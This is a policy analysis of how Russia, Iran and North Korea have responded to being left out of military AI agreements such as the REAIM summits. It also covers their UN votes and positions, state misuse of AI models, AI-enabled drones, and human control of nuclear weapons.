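Russia's case against a new working group is less convincing. The UN does have a serious cash shortage, and governments would have to spend time on the group's rules. But Vorontsov was proud that Russia had initiated an open-ended group on cybersecurity. He called it one of the most efficient in UN history and welcomed the permanent body that will replace it. That body will decide both political and procedural matters by consensus. A group on military AI might not, because its rules would still have to be agreed. Russia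 may oppose the group for that reason, although it hasn't said so.

### What would an invitation change?

If Kenya invited Russia to the next REAIM summit, in Nairobi, early enough for Russian diplomats to comment on the draft, that would answer the complaint that REAIM ignores Russia's views. Russia could also no longer say that it had received a finished text from a group it wasn't allowed to join.

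Several of Russia's other procedural complaints would remain. The summit would still be outside the UN, and the other countries could still endorse a text over Russia's objections. Companies and civil society groups would probably take part too, while Russia wants them to have at most an advisory role, on topics within their expertise.

Russia also rejects some results of meetings it took part in. In the working paper, it argued that future talks should draw only on documents that every state supports. It said that using the Pact for the Future, a broad UN agreement from 2024, or three General Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons and military AI would "complicate constructive work", because some countries had opposed them or distanced themselves. Russia had participated fully in all four cases, but that evidently did not satisfy it when other countries could outvote it.

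The disagreement over substance would be even harder to resolve. The summits have "responsible" in their name and exist largely to develop the kind of standards that Russia considers premature. China, for comparison, attended the 2024 summit in Seoul but still declined to endorse the Blueprint.

Some evidence also suggests that Russia cares about procedure for its own sake. In 2019 it helped to write 11 principles for autonomous weapons in the convention and joined the consensus on them, and it now says that its national law fully provides for them. It has never endorsed the Political Declaration, which was open to every state but drafted by the United States. The comparison is imperfect, because in 2019 Russia could have vetoed any principle it found too demanding.

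So Russia might well send a delegation to Nairobi if invited. But it would probably endorse only a weaker text, or at least one that left most decisions to each state. Kenya would then have to consider whether the countries that wanted a stronger text would still think the summit worthwhile.

Russia has a separate complaint about access to technology, which an invitation to a summit would not resolve. It wants equal access to AI, especially for developing countries, and often presents itself as their ally. Foreign minister Sergey Lavrov said in December 2025 that Russia was working on AI regulation with countries of the "global majority", a Russian term for most of the non-Western world (TASS, 2025). Summit hosts can do little about access, because the governments that control exports of chips and software decide who gets them.

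### The Russian and Chinese statements of May 2026

When Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, their governments issued two documents. One is a declaration on a "multipolar world", meaning one that no single power dominates. It includes the principle that rules developed by "a narrow circle of states" should not replace generally recognised international law. The Kremlin published the Russian text, and *Russia & China issue Declaration on Multipolarity* (Lottaz, 2026) contains Geoffrey Roberts's translation.

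The declaration is about international relations as a whole and never mentions AI, although this wording resembles Russia's complaint about REAIM. Russia had already used the phrase about military AI months earlier, in Vorontsov's October speech. China's support for the general principle therefore doesn't show that it shares Russia's opinion of the summits, and China has endorsed several summit texts, including the first REAIM document.

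The other document, a much longer joint statement, does discuss AI. The two leaders signed it on 20 May, as China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping and Russian President Vladimir Putin Meet the Press* (2026) confirms. In fromcyberia's English translation, Russia and China objected that some countries were using AI as a "geopolitical tool" to stay dominant. Fromcyberia takes this to mean the United States. Russia and China also called for more cooperation on AI's risks. The AI passage, which appears in English in *China and Russia agree joint statement on Further Strengthening Comprehensive Strategic Cooperation*, doesn't mention either series of summits.

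In the same passage, Russia welcomed a Chinese plan for a World AI Cooperation Organization. This support is a little awkward after Russia's warning that new forums for military AI would fragment the discussion. The two positions don't strictly conflict, because the Chinese organisation has a wider subject. But it would also begin as one country's initiative with voluntary membership, and Russia doesn't seem to object to China starting a forum this way.

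### Iran: unequal access and binding rules

Iran also replied to the Secretary-General in 2025. It made six short points and did not mention REAIM, the AI summits or its absence from them.

Iran's clearest worry is unequal development. It warned that the digital divide between countries could become an "AI Divide", and argued that only a UN process based on consensus would include everyone. It said such a process would also hold back "exclusivist national approaches", but didn't explain what it meant by that. The phrase may refer to rules that a single country writes or to export restrictions, since "national" doesn't fit a summit with 80 governments very well.

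Iran objects to exclusive rule-making, but in general terms. It hasn't asked for a place at the summits, at least in this document, and it is unclear whether Iran would want one.

Iran and Russia both want the UN to work by consensus, and both dislike the phrase "responsible application". Iran called it too abstract and open to political misuse, much as Russia did, but also proposed replacing it with "peaceful application". That would be a significant change, because a rule about responsible use would still allow armed forces to fight with AI, within limits. Iran said that it supported only peaceful uses, though it added that armed forces could benefit from AI peacefully. It gave no examples of such benefits, and it is unclear how a targeting system could count as a peaceful use.

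Russia and Iran disagree about how international law applies to AI weapons. Russia considers existing law fully applicable and sees no need for more. Iran thought it premature to say that the law applied in full, and wrote that the legal framework might have to adapt. Iran probably considers existing law inadequate rather than seeking to escape the law of armed conflict, since it also said that it would prefer legally binding arrangements to political texts or norms.

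Attending a REAIM summit would give Iran little of what it wants, since the summits produce voluntary texts outside the UN. Iran's own plan for a binding agreement by consensus would also be hard to achieve, because it would need Russia's consent and Russia doesn't want new restrictions.

The New Delhi declaration was easier for Iran to endorse because it dealt with spreading access to AI, which Iran had said it cared about. It was also voluntary and separate from the UN, but a government that prefers binding rules can still endorse a mild political text in the meantime.

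### North Korea: no known statement

North Korea's government isn't known to have commented on any of the summits, the Political Declaration or its own absence. Its state media may have published comments that went unnoticed abroad.

North Korea was not among the 31 states whose replies appeared in the Secretary-General's 2025 report. Its absence is weak evidence of its views, because the United States was also absent and more than 160 UN members did not reply in time.

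North Korea's closest thing to a public position is its vote in December 2024 against the General Assembly's first resolution on military AI, which South Korea had co-sponsored. Russia was the only other state to vote against it. The vote doesn't show whether North Korea objected to the text, the sponsors or the summits they had hosted.

North Korea also supported a Russian resolution on the governance of AI, which a General Assembly committee adopted in November 2026. Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) lists North Korea as a co-sponsor, along with Belarus, Burkina Faso and Nicaragua. Dmitry Chumakov, a Russian diplomat at the UN, said the resolution's supporters wanted a digital future without the "diktat" of certain countries and corporations, but North Korea may have had other reasons, such as its alliance with Russia. The resolution doesn't cover military AI, so North Korea's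 support for it doesn't show what the country thinks of REAIM.

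## How do they act in forums where they have a seat?

The three governments have mostly been uncooperative on military AI even in forums open to them, which suggests that being left out is not their only objection. Russia has voted against every General Assembly resolution on the subject whose voting record is known. North Korea has usually done the same, and Iran has abstained. All three have been more cooperative on civilian AI.

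### The hosts take the subject to the General Assembly

The Netherlands and South Korea, which hosted the first two REAIM summits, brought military AI to the First Committee in autumn 2024. Their draft only encouraged states to help developing countries voluntarily and asked the Secretary-General for a report on governments' views. The report would focus on uses of AI other than autonomous weapons, which the GGE already covered. The Dutch delegate wanted to take account of as many positions as possible, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*.

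The committee approved the draft by 165 votes to 2. Russia and North Korea voted against it, and Iran abstained along with Belarus, Ethiopia, Nicaragua, Saudi Arabia and Syria. The General Assembly adopted it as resolution 79/239 on 24 December 2024, by 159 votes to 2 with 5 abstentions, according to the United Nations.

In the General Assembly, unlike at the summits, Russia could propose changes, speak and vote, and the Secretary-General asked for its views. But the draft resolution came from two governments that had refused to invite Russia to their summits, and it used the summits' phrase, "responsible" AI. Russia may have voted against it partly because of who sponsored it.

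The resolutions on autonomous weapons are a clearer test, because Austria, which has never hosted a REAIM summit, put forward the first two. Russia voted against the first in 2023, while Iran and North Korea abstained (Human Rights Watch, 2024). A year later, North Korea joined Russia in voting against the second, according to a later Human Rights Watch page (2024). The mutual defence treaty that North Korea and Russia signed in June 2024 may explain the change, though the texts of the two resolutions also differed.

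The table shows the final vote in the General Assembly, except for the 2024 resolution on military AI, where it shows the vote in the First Committee.

| Resolution | Against | Abstaining | Russia | Iran | North Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, 2023 | 4 | 11 | Against | Abstained | Abstained |
| Autonomous weapons, 2024 | 3 | 15 | Against | Abstained | Against |
| Military AI, 2024 (79/239) | 2 | 6 | Against | Abstained | Against |
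| Autonomous weapons, 2025 | 6 | 7 | Against | Abstained | Against |
| Military AI, 2025 (80/58) | 5 | 5 | Against | Abstained | Against |
| AI in nuclear command systems, 2025 | 9 | 44 | Against | Not among those against | Against |

More countries voted with Russia against the resolution demanding that humans keep control of nuclear command systems. They included France, Britain, the United States and Israel. Possessing nuclear weapons probably explains that vote better than exclusion from a summit does.

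### What they objected to in 2025

The Netherlands and South Korea submitted a second draft in 2025. Its main addition was three days of informal talks in Geneva, open to every UN member. The Dutch delegate said the sponsors had no fixed endpoint and wanted to go step by step.

The General Assembly adopted the text in December as resolution 80/58, by 167 votes to 5. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, the United States, Israel and Burundi joined Russia and North Korea in voting against it. Iran abstained again, as did Argentina, Belarus, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia.

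Russia had explained its position to the First Committee on 6 November. It repeated its complaint that the sponsors were promoting Western ideas and an exclusive summit, REAIM, according to a machine-generated transcript (UN Transcripts, *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting*, 2025).

Most of Russia's other objections were about the draft's content and the planned Geneva talks, not invitations. It said the draft exaggerated the risks of military AI and that the technology could reduce errors. It did not want the text to apply human rights law to military technology or to give companies, academics and civil society groups a role. It also complained that the sponsors had not settled how the Geneva talks would work or who would approve the final report. It feared a repeat of that May's talks on autonomous weapons in New York, where it said a limited number of states had restated well-known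 positions.

Russia opposed open UN talks in Geneva more firmly than it opposed a mention of the summits that had shut it out. The committee voted separately on 14 paragraphs. Russia said it would only abstain on the two that it accused of promoting REAIM and similar formats, but would vote against those on "responsible" use, the role of outside groups and the Geneva talks. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) gives results that fit this plan. Nobody voted against the two REAIM paragraphs, while between one and four states opposed each of the others that Russia had singled out.

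Russia also argued that the UN Disarmament Commission could hold a similar discussion at no extra cost. UN officials had estimated that the Geneva talks on AI would cost about $78,000. At the same meeting, the committee approved the new permanent body on cybersecurity without a vote. Officials estimated that its conference services alone would cost an extra $467,000 in 2026. Russia favours that body, so cost probably wasn't its main reason for opposing the AI talks.

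Iran repeated the main objections from its written reply to the Secretary-General and added that every state had an inalienable right to develop new technology, and that a few countries should not monopolise it. Iran said it would vote against four paragraphs because they contained the word "responsible". Only two states voted against two of those paragraphs, and they were Russia and Iran if both voted as they had announced.

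North Korea, Israel and Burundi are not on Reaching Critical Will's list of countries that explained their votes on the resolution. North Korea did explain its vote on the nuclear test-ban treaty during the same session, so it does use these debates when a subject matters enough to it.

The United States voted for the 2024 resolution. Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that in 2025, under a new president, it warned that the text could lead to "a global governance regime" with centralised control of AI. The United States had been welcome at both REAIM summits and still ended up voting the same way as Russia, which shows that an invitation doesn't guarantee a government's continued support.

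### The Geneva talks and the vote in autumn 2026

The talks took place from 15 to 17 June 2026. Russia had voted against holding them, but it took part and submitted a working paper. The United States did not attend.

Experts described how armed forces already use AI. Klare reported that one example was the Maven Smart System, which had helped American forces identify targets in Iran during the US-Israeli airstrikes of February to April 2026. Many participants worried that such systems leave commanders less time to think, making unintended escalation and civilian deaths more likely. Some also warned about AI in nuclear command systems.

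The participants discussed responses including a binding ban on AI in targeting, exchanges of information, and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people, but they didn't agree on any of them. Russia was "adamantly opposed" to any binding measures. Most participants did think further talks would be useful.

Russia deserves credit for taking part, since it could have stayed away as the United States did. But it risked very little by going, because the meeting could not adopt rules and its only formal product was to be a factual summary by UN staff. Klare does not say whether Iran or North Korea took part, although Iran had an obvious interest in a discussion of the system used to find targets on its territory.

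On 30 October 2026 the First Committee approved a third resolution from the Netherlands and South Korea, with 171 states in favour. *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (Nguyen, 2026) reported that it provides for a "structured dialogue" on the responsible military use of AI. The sponsors kept the word that Russia and Iran dislike most and still gained votes. The total does not show how the three states voted, but at most 22 of the UN's 193 members can have opposed the text, abstained or missed the vote.

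### Russia at the OSCE

Russia has gone further in a smaller organisation, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), where it tried to stop the discussion. The OSCE works by consensus and has 57 participating states, including Russia, Ukraine, the United States and the countries of Central Asia. On 26 February 2025 Spain, as chair of the OSCE's Forum for Security Co-operation, held a discussion there on the responsible military use of new technologies.

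Iulia Zhdanova, the acting head of the Russian delegation, argued in *Statement by Ms. Iulia Zhdanova* (2025) that the subject had "absolutely no relevance" to the forum. She said the GGE and the UN Disarmament Commission were already discussing it, and the OSCE lacked the expertise. She suspected that "certain European countries" would use the forum to impose principles of responsible use and so settle the direction of the Geneva talks in advance. She said a single discussion for "enlightenment" was enough, and warned that any attempt to put the subject back on the agenda would have "no chance of gaining consensus", which Russia itself could block.

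Zhdanova then criticized the Paris declaration on human control, which about 25 states had endorsed two weeks earlier. She called it divisive because of "its content, extremely limited composition and one-sided geographical representation", and said it had created a bad starting point for the GGE's session the following month.

The complaint about numbers was fair, since 25 states is a small group. But Zhdanova mentioned the content first, and the rest of her statement suggests that more endorsers would not have satisfied Russia. She opposed new restrictions on autonomous weapons, as Russia did in its reply to the UN that year, and rejected any attempt to make "responsible use" the only basis for future rules. She left room for treaties or less binding agreements based on other ideas.

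About a third of the statement was about Ukraine. Other delegations had accused Russia of using advanced weapons irresponsibly. Zhdanova called the accusations unfounded or fabricated, and said Russia's use of such weapons complied strictly with international law. She accused Ukraine of deliberately attacking civilians with drones, killing 98 people in the first half of 2024 by Russia's count, and of striking nuclear power plants and an oil pumping station. She didn't mention any civilians killed by Russian drones. The exchange helps to explain why Russia distrusts the word "responsible", which other countries were already using to judge its conduct in the war.

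Russia had a plausible reason for keeping the subject off the OSCE's agenda. Most participating states are European, many were arming Ukraine, and a separate discussion could have complicated the talks in Geneva. But Russia was a full member with a veto, so it could have used the forum to argue for its own approach without the risk of having a text imposed on it.

### The talks where Russia has a veto

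Russia has been more cooperative in the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems. Neither Iran nor North Korea has joined the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, under which the group meets, so these talks can't be used to judge how either would behave as a full member. Iran's absence from the convention is a little surprising, because it says it wants binding rules agreed by consensus, and the convention is one of the few places where it could press for them with a veto.

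The group's main achievement with Russian support is the set of 11 guiding principles from 2019. They affirm that:

- the law of armed conflict applies fully to autonomous weapons;
- humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to a machine;
- states should review the legality of new weapons;
- developers should assess and reduce risks during design, testing and deployment;
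- states should consider safeguards against hacking, theft by terrorists and proliferation.

The REAIM texts share many ideas with the 2019 principles. One of those principles even refers to a "responsible chain of human command and control", although "responsible" there comes from the older law of armed conflict and doesn't imply a judgment of any country's behaviour. So Russia can accept a fair number of these ideas when it has helped to write the text.

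The principles also suited Russia. They set no new legal limits and state that the talks should not hold back peaceful uses of the technology. They also describe the convention as an appropriate place to deal with the subject, which keeps the discussion in a body where Russia has a veto. Russia was already arguing against a treaty on autonomous weapons in 2019, four years before the first REAIM summit, so its exclusion from the summits can't have caused that position.

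The group made more progress in September 2026, when 128 countries under a Dutch chair reached consensus on a document that could lead to global rules, according to The Hague Insider's *Consensus in Geneva* (2026). Russia must at least have decided not to block it.

Russia was less accommodating in November, when the convention's members had to decide what to do with the document. The members, including Russia, committed to developing regulations by 2028, but Russia's opposition weakened the agreement, according to Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also held the United States responsible and noted that the agreement left open whether the rules would be legally binding.

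### Civilian AI at the UN and in BRICS

The General Assembly set up two civilian bodies in 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members who assess the technology's risks and effects, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a regular meeting for governments and others. Russia, Iran and North Korea did not vote against the panel when the Assembly approved it in February 2026. Only the United States and Paraguay did, according to Broadband Breakfast's *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'* (2026).

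Russia takes both bodies seriously and sees opportunities in this kind of work. Interfax reported that in December 2025 the Russian foreign ministry's board stressed the demand for promoting the country's AI "experience and solutions" in developing countries.

The Russian resolution that North Korea co-sponsored in November 2026 backed the panel and the dialogue. A General Assembly committee approved it 79 to 57. The draft called for technology transfer, stronger "digital sovereignty" and a central role for the UN, according to the Russian legal news agency RAPSI. It also said that human rights must be protected throughout an AI system's life, Kommersant reported, whereas a year earlier Russia had objected to applying human rights law to military AI.

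EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reported that, among the draft's opponents, the United States thought it favoured particular technologies. The European Union said the draft was an attempt to influence a separate UN process before the real discussions there had begun. Britain pointed out that the text did not have consensus.

Britain's objection resembled Russia's own argument in June 2026 that talks on military AI should rely only on documents that every state supports. Five months later Russia pushed through a text on civilian AI that 57 states opposed. Dmitry Chumakov, the Russian diplomat who presented it, said that Moscow had not meant to split the consensus and had removed the most disputed passages during the negotiations. Russia has never promised to seek consensus on every subject, but the episode suggests that it values the consensus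 rule most when it expects to be in the minority.

BRICS is another forum where Russia and Iran have seats and North Korea does not. In July 2025, its leaders adopted a statement in Rio de Janeiro that put the UN at the centre of AI governance and called for fairer access to the technology. BRICS admits countries by invitation and has far fewer members than a REAIM summit has participants, but Russia doesn't treat it as a "narrow circle". This may be because Russia is a member, or because the statement leaves rule-making to the UN.

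### Do they simply endorse what costs nothing?

The New Delhi declaration and the 2019 principles are the best evidence that Russia will join an agreement when it has a fair chance to do so. Iran's endorsement in New Delhi is similar evidence about Iran. But neither text required either government to change its policy, so the endorsements could also mean that governments will endorse anything that requires no change from them.

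Light commitments aren't enough to win Russia's support, however. Russia voted against resolution 79/239, which asked only for its opinion, and resolution 80/58, which added three days of talks. Both required about as little of Russia as the New Delhi declaration did.

Russia may have treated these texts differently because of what it expected each to lead to. The New Delhi declaration was about spreading access to civilian AI and was unlikely to lead to limits on weapons. The 2019 principles could have led to limits, but only with Russia's consent. The General Assembly's military resolutions could also lead to limits, and a majority could keep that process going without Russia. The Dutch delegate promised that the sponsors had no fixed endpoint, probably to reassure other states, but a government that wants no new rules might worry more about an open-ended process than a modest, finished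 one.

This explanation fits Russia's record, but it is almost too flexible, because nearly any vote against a harmless text can be attributed to fear of a later one. The negotiations on autonomous weapons should provide a harder test by 2028, since Russia has a seat there, helps draft the text and can veto it. If Russia accepts real limits on its weapons there, procedure mattered a great deal to it. If it blocks them, a better invitation to REAIM would probably not have won its support for strict rules either.

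The explanation fits Iran less well. Iran says it prefers binding rules, which would constrain it more than a declaration, and it abstains on the UN resolutions instead of opposing them. For North Korea, there is too little evidence to choose between the explanations. It has voted against military texts and co-sponsored a civilian one, each time on the same side as Russia.

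## Which aims of these agreements depend on the three states?

Some aims of the AI agreements hardly depend on Russia, Iran or North Korea, while others can fail if even one of them refuses to take part. Research on the safety of the most advanced models can go ahead without them. A promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons is worth much less without Russia, which has the largest nuclear arsenal and is not known to have made that promise.

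### One strong country, all countries, or the weakest one

Global public goods are things that benefit every country, including those that did nothing to provide them. The economist Scott Barrett, in *Why cooperate*, sorts them by whose effort decides the result.

- For some goals a *single best effort* is enough. If one country can deflect an asteroid, everyone is safe, however little the others did. The danger is that each capable country waits for another to pay.
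- Other goals depend on *aggregate effort*. Greenhouse gas emissions add up, so a large emitter that refuses to cut them does a lot of damage and a small one very little.
- A *weakest-link* goal depends on whoever does least. Polio can return from any country where it still circulates. After parts of northern Nigeria suspended vaccination in 2003, the virus spread to countries that had already got rid of it.

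Asteroids, climate change and polio were also among Barrett's examples in a talk about the book, Carnegie Council's *Why Cooperate* (2007).

Several of the military promises belong in Barrett's separate chapter on mutual restraint, which covers agreements about what states should not do. It is still useful to ask whether one country breaking such a promise would ruin the result for everyone or only make it somewhat worse.

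### The safety of the most advanced models

The countries at Bletchley Park resolved to support research on the safety of frontier AI. This aim comes close to needing only a single best effort. If a laboratory in London finds a reliable way to tell when a model is deceiving its users, it can publish the method, and Russian developers can adopt it even if their government has signed nothing. Russia has good mathematicians who might have helped, but the research can proceed without them.

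Ensuring that nobody releases a dangerous model is harder, because one careless developer may be enough to defeat this aim. But it depends only on the few developers who can build such a model, and nearly all of them are American or Chinese.

Russia is far behind the United States in computing power. Its fastest publicly ranked supercomputer in 2025, Yandex's Chervonenkis, has 1,592 of Nvidia's A100 chips. In 2024 the American company xAI built a cluster of 100,000 H100s, a newer chip that can do about three times as many calculations per second, making the cluster roughly 200 times as powerful as Chervonenkis. American companies have built larger ones since. Russia may have undisclosed machines, and smugglers get some chips past the export controls that Western countries imposed in 2022, but together these are probably not enough to close the gap.

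The gap in models is harder to measure. Sber, Russia's largest bank, released a model with 702 billion parameters in November 2025, so Russian engineers can train large systems, though size is a poor guide to quality. T-Bank, another Russian bank, built its T-Pro model on Qwen, an openly released model from the Chinese company Alibaba. At the end of 2024, Vladimir Putin ordered his government and Sber to work with China on AI, which suggests he didn't expect Russia to catch up alone.

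Iran and North Korea are less advanced in AI than Russia. Iran presented a prototype of a national AI platform in March 2025, and officials said it used open-source software. North Korean universities publish AI research, but the country isn't known to have trained a large language model close to the best.

For now, the absence of all three states does little harm to this aim. That could change if China sold Russia large numbers of advanced chips, or if training became much cheaper. Even now, a Russian bank may be able to build a model that only the leading developers could build in 2023.

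### Misuse by a weak developer

A government can misuse a model it didn't train. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can download them, and running a model takes far less hardware than training it. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open models were about three months behind the best models of any kind, on average, so a country whose own models are years behind can still use one that is only months behind.

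Preventing misuse depends largely on the least cooperative countries, at least in the worst cases, because a group that launches a destructive cyberattack needs only one country willing to employ or shelter it.

In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency team reported malicious software that sent requests to an open version of Qwen, a Chinese model, and used the answers to choose its next steps. The team linked the software, with moderate confidence, to a hacking group that Western governments connect to Russian military intelligence.

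AI companies have published similar reports about their own services. Google said in January 2025 that Iranian groups were the heaviest users of its Gemini model among the state-backed hackers it had identified. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that North Koreans had used its model Claude to get and keep remote jobs at American companies under false identities. These jobs bring in money for the North Korean government, and some of the workers apparently couldn't have done them without Claude.

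These reports need to be read with care because the companies can't see what anyone does with a downloaded model, so they probably miss a good deal. Google found that AI had made hackers faster at familiar tasks but had not given them new abilities, though that finding is about models from 2024. A state can also do great damage without much help from AI. The FBI blamed North Korea for the theft of about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025, and there's no public evidence that AI was important to it.

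All three states matter a lot to this aim, but their signatures may not. If a government directs the hackers itself, a promise to prevent misuse would require it to stop doing something it has chosen to do and usually denies. It may be more useful to intervene with the companies that release the models, because a safeguard they add before release reaches users in every country, although skilled users can often remove it afterwards. The American and Chinese governments are the important ones for that purpose.

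### AI on the battlefield

Much of the REAIM texts and the Political Declaration is about ordinary military care, such as testing a system, training its operators and checking that it is lawful. Each country that takes this care reduces harm, even if Russia does not. If the Dutch army tests its targeting software properly, fewer civilians die from Dutch mistakes. But an army in a large war accounts for far more of the total harm than an army at peace, so Russia matters more here than most of the countries that endorsed the texts.

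The best public evidence about Russian AI weapons comes from captured drones. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service described the V2U, a Russian attack drone that it said could search for and select targets on its own. The drone carried a small Nvidia computer on a Chinese-made board. Ukrainian officers reported a similar computer in a Shahed-type drone the same month.

Ukraine has an interest in stressing the danger, but it published photographs of the parts, and faking them would be risky. The photographs show that the drones could run image-recognition software, but not how often a drone picked a target without a person's approval or whether it could tell an army lorry from an ambulance.

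Russian claims are less reliable. Dmitry Rogozin, a former head of the Russian space agency, said in early 2023 a ground robot called Marker would go to Ukraine and recognise American and German tanks automatically. There is no public evidence that it ever destroyed one.

Iran designed the Shahed drone, and Russia has fired thousands of them at Ukraine. The basic version needs no AI because it flies to coordinates entered before launch. Iranian state media said in 2023 that a naval cruise missile, the Abu Mahdi, used AI to plan its route, but outsiders have had little chance to verify this. Iran matters more for its exports, since other armies can add better computers to a cheap drone, as Russia apparently has.

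North Korean state media reported in March 2025 that Kim Jong Un had watched tests of attack drones equipped with AI. The published pictures show explosions, which a drone flown by a human could also have caused. But North Korean soldiers have fought alongside Russians in Russia's Kursk region, so their army has had a chance to learn from people who use such weapons every day.

Ukraine, Russia's main opponent, has joined most of the texts that Russia has not. It told the UN in 2025 that it had joined the Bletchley, Paris and REAIM texts and the Political Declaration, although it is missing from the Dutch list of endorsers of the first REAIM document. It also develops and uses military AI. The dangers it listed include the hasty use of immature AI in weapons, especially if the system is bad at identifying targets. It noted that no multilateral framework limits the spread of such weapons. A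 country fighting for survival can evidently endorse voluntary rules, but its endorsement doesn't show how much it tests a new drone before sending it to the front.

The REAIM texts also aim to prevent accidental escalation. Each pair of rivals needs its own arrangement for this, and the arrangement fails if either side won't respond. A crisis line between Spain and the Netherlands will not stop a Russian drone that strays into Poland from starting a conflict. Russia, Iran and North Korea each belong to at least one of the most dangerous pairs.

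### Human control of nuclear weapons

If one nuclear-armed state lets a faulty system cause a launch, the care that the others take with their systems may not matter. The goal of human control therefore depends on the least careful of the nine states that have nuclear weapons. SIPRI, a research institute in Stockholm, estimates that Russia had about 5,460 warheads in January 2025 and North Korea about 50. Iran had none.

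Governments have described human control in several ways.

| Text | Who supported it | What people must control |
|---|---|---|
| American, British and French pledge, 2022; repeated in October 2025 | The three governments | All actions critical to informing and carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Political Declaration, first version, February 2023 | The United States, which drafted it | The same, but the November 2023 version has no nuclear measure |
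| REAIM Blueprint, September 2024 | 61 states, without Russia or China | The same |
| Statement by Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, November 2024 | The United States and China | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| General Assembly resolution 80/23, December 2025 | 118 states, none of them nuclear-armed | The whole system of nuclear command, control and communications |

The Biden–Xi wording requires a human to make the decision to launch, while the American, British and French wording also requires human involvement in the analysis that informs it. Suppose that a program sorts satellite and radar signals and tells a president that missiles are on their way, and the president has ten minutes and no other source of information. If the president orders a launch, a human has made the decision, as the Biden–Xi wording requires, but the program's output may have determined it.

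Something similar happened without AI in September 1983, when a Soviet warning system reported American missiles that did not exist. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm. His job was to inform the decision, and only the broader wording would clearly protect a role like his.

The first version of the Political Declaration included a call for states to maintain human control over nuclear weapons, in the same broad terms the three Western governments used. None of the ten measures in the current version mentions nuclear weapons. A plausible reason is that Washington wanted more endorsers, and nearly all the potential ones had no nuclear weapons. As a result, Russia could endorse the declaration without promising anything specific about its nuclear forces.

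The Blueprint kept the broad wording, but neither Russia nor China endorsed it. Two months later, Xi agreed to the narrower wording with Biden. China was evidently willing to make this kind of promise, at least in a meeting with another nuclear power and in words it had helped choose.

### Resolution 80/23

Mexico took the subject to the UN General Assembly in 2025. The resulting resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), demands human control and oversight of nuclear command systems until states have eliminated nuclear weapons. It urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies confirming that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" to use the weapons. It also warns that AI could leave people less time to react, and that false outputs or an intruder in the system could cause an unintended launch.

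The resolution makes many demands but sets up very little. When Mexico presented the draft, it stressed that the text proposed no new mechanism or process and would cost nothing, according to the machine-generated transcript in the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). Mexico had been revising the draft since July to win more support. Egypt complained afterwards that the sponsors had given up much of their ambition and the nuclear powers had still not supported the text, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025).

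Egypt was right about the vote. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* points out that six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against the resolution and the other three, China, India and Pakistan, abstained.

States could oppose the resolution and still support human control. Britain, France and the United States objected that the text said too little about the benefits of AI, but they repeated their own broad pledge in the same joint statement, France's *Explanation of vote After the vote* (2025). The United States did so even though Donald Trump's administration had abandoned several of its predecessor's positions on military AI. India abstained because it thought the subject needed more discussion, but told the committee that humans would take any decision to use its nuclear weapons.

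Iran voted in favour. It said that nuclear decisions "must never be delegated to autonomous systems" and accused unnamed states of putting technological advantage ahead of collective security. Iran has no nuclear weapons, so it gave up nothing by taking this position. Still, its support for this text after objecting to the Dutch and South Korean one suggests that it judges military AI resolutions individually.

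### Russia's own position

Russia explained its vote on 30 October 2025, arguing mainly that the resolution came too early. According to the United Nations transcript, the Russian delegate objected, as Russia usually does, that key terms were undefined, in this case "artificial intelligence" and "human control". He said that any promise would therefore be speculative and open to different readings. He also objected to separating AI from the wider nuclear balance, and said that the discussion belonged mainly among states with nuclear weapons. He urged other countries to vote against the text.

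Other states also raised Russia's point about definitions. India said that countries understood some of the concepts differently. Switzerland, which voted in favour, thought the text ignored what is specific about human control over nuclear weapons.

An American delegate told the committee that Russia had tested Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone, during the committee's session. A person would presumably order its launch, but the drone could then travel very far on its own. Whether that counts as human control depends on whether anyone can recall it, and none of the pledges addresses recall.

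Uncertainty about definitions doesn't fully explain Russia's silence, though, because China, India and the three Western governments faced the same uncertainty and still said that humans would decide. The Russian delegate gave no such assurance. Paul Dean, a US State Department official, had said in May 2024 that Washington would welcome a pledge like its own from Russia and China. China made one with Biden that November, but Russia isn't known to have made one.

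This doesn't mean that Russia intends to let a machine decide. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to ensure it could retaliate even if a first strike killed its leaders, and people who worked on it have said that it left the final step to a few officers in a bunker. Their accounts suggest that Soviet commanders did not want a fully automatic launch, but the accounts describe the system in the 1980s and may not apply to the current version.

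Russia could make the pledge on its own at any time, so leaving it out of REAIM probably isn't what prevents it from doing so. It has said that it would rather discuss the subject with other nuclear powers than at a summit of 90 countries. Talks among the five permanent members of the Security Council, all nuclear powers, would therefore be more relevant than an invitation to Nairobi. Nobody could check a Russian pledge by inspecting the software in Russia's command centres, but the pledge would still give Russian officers a rule to cite against a risky proposal and other governments a specific commitment to ask about.

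North Korea's position is more worrying in one respect. Under a law it passed in 2022, a strike will follow "automatically and immediately" if an enemy attack endangers the command of its nuclear forces. "Automatically" may refer to standing orders that officers would carry out, rather than to a computer's decision. But the government is still planning for a launch without a new decision by its leader, and its 50 warheads make that a concern for every country.

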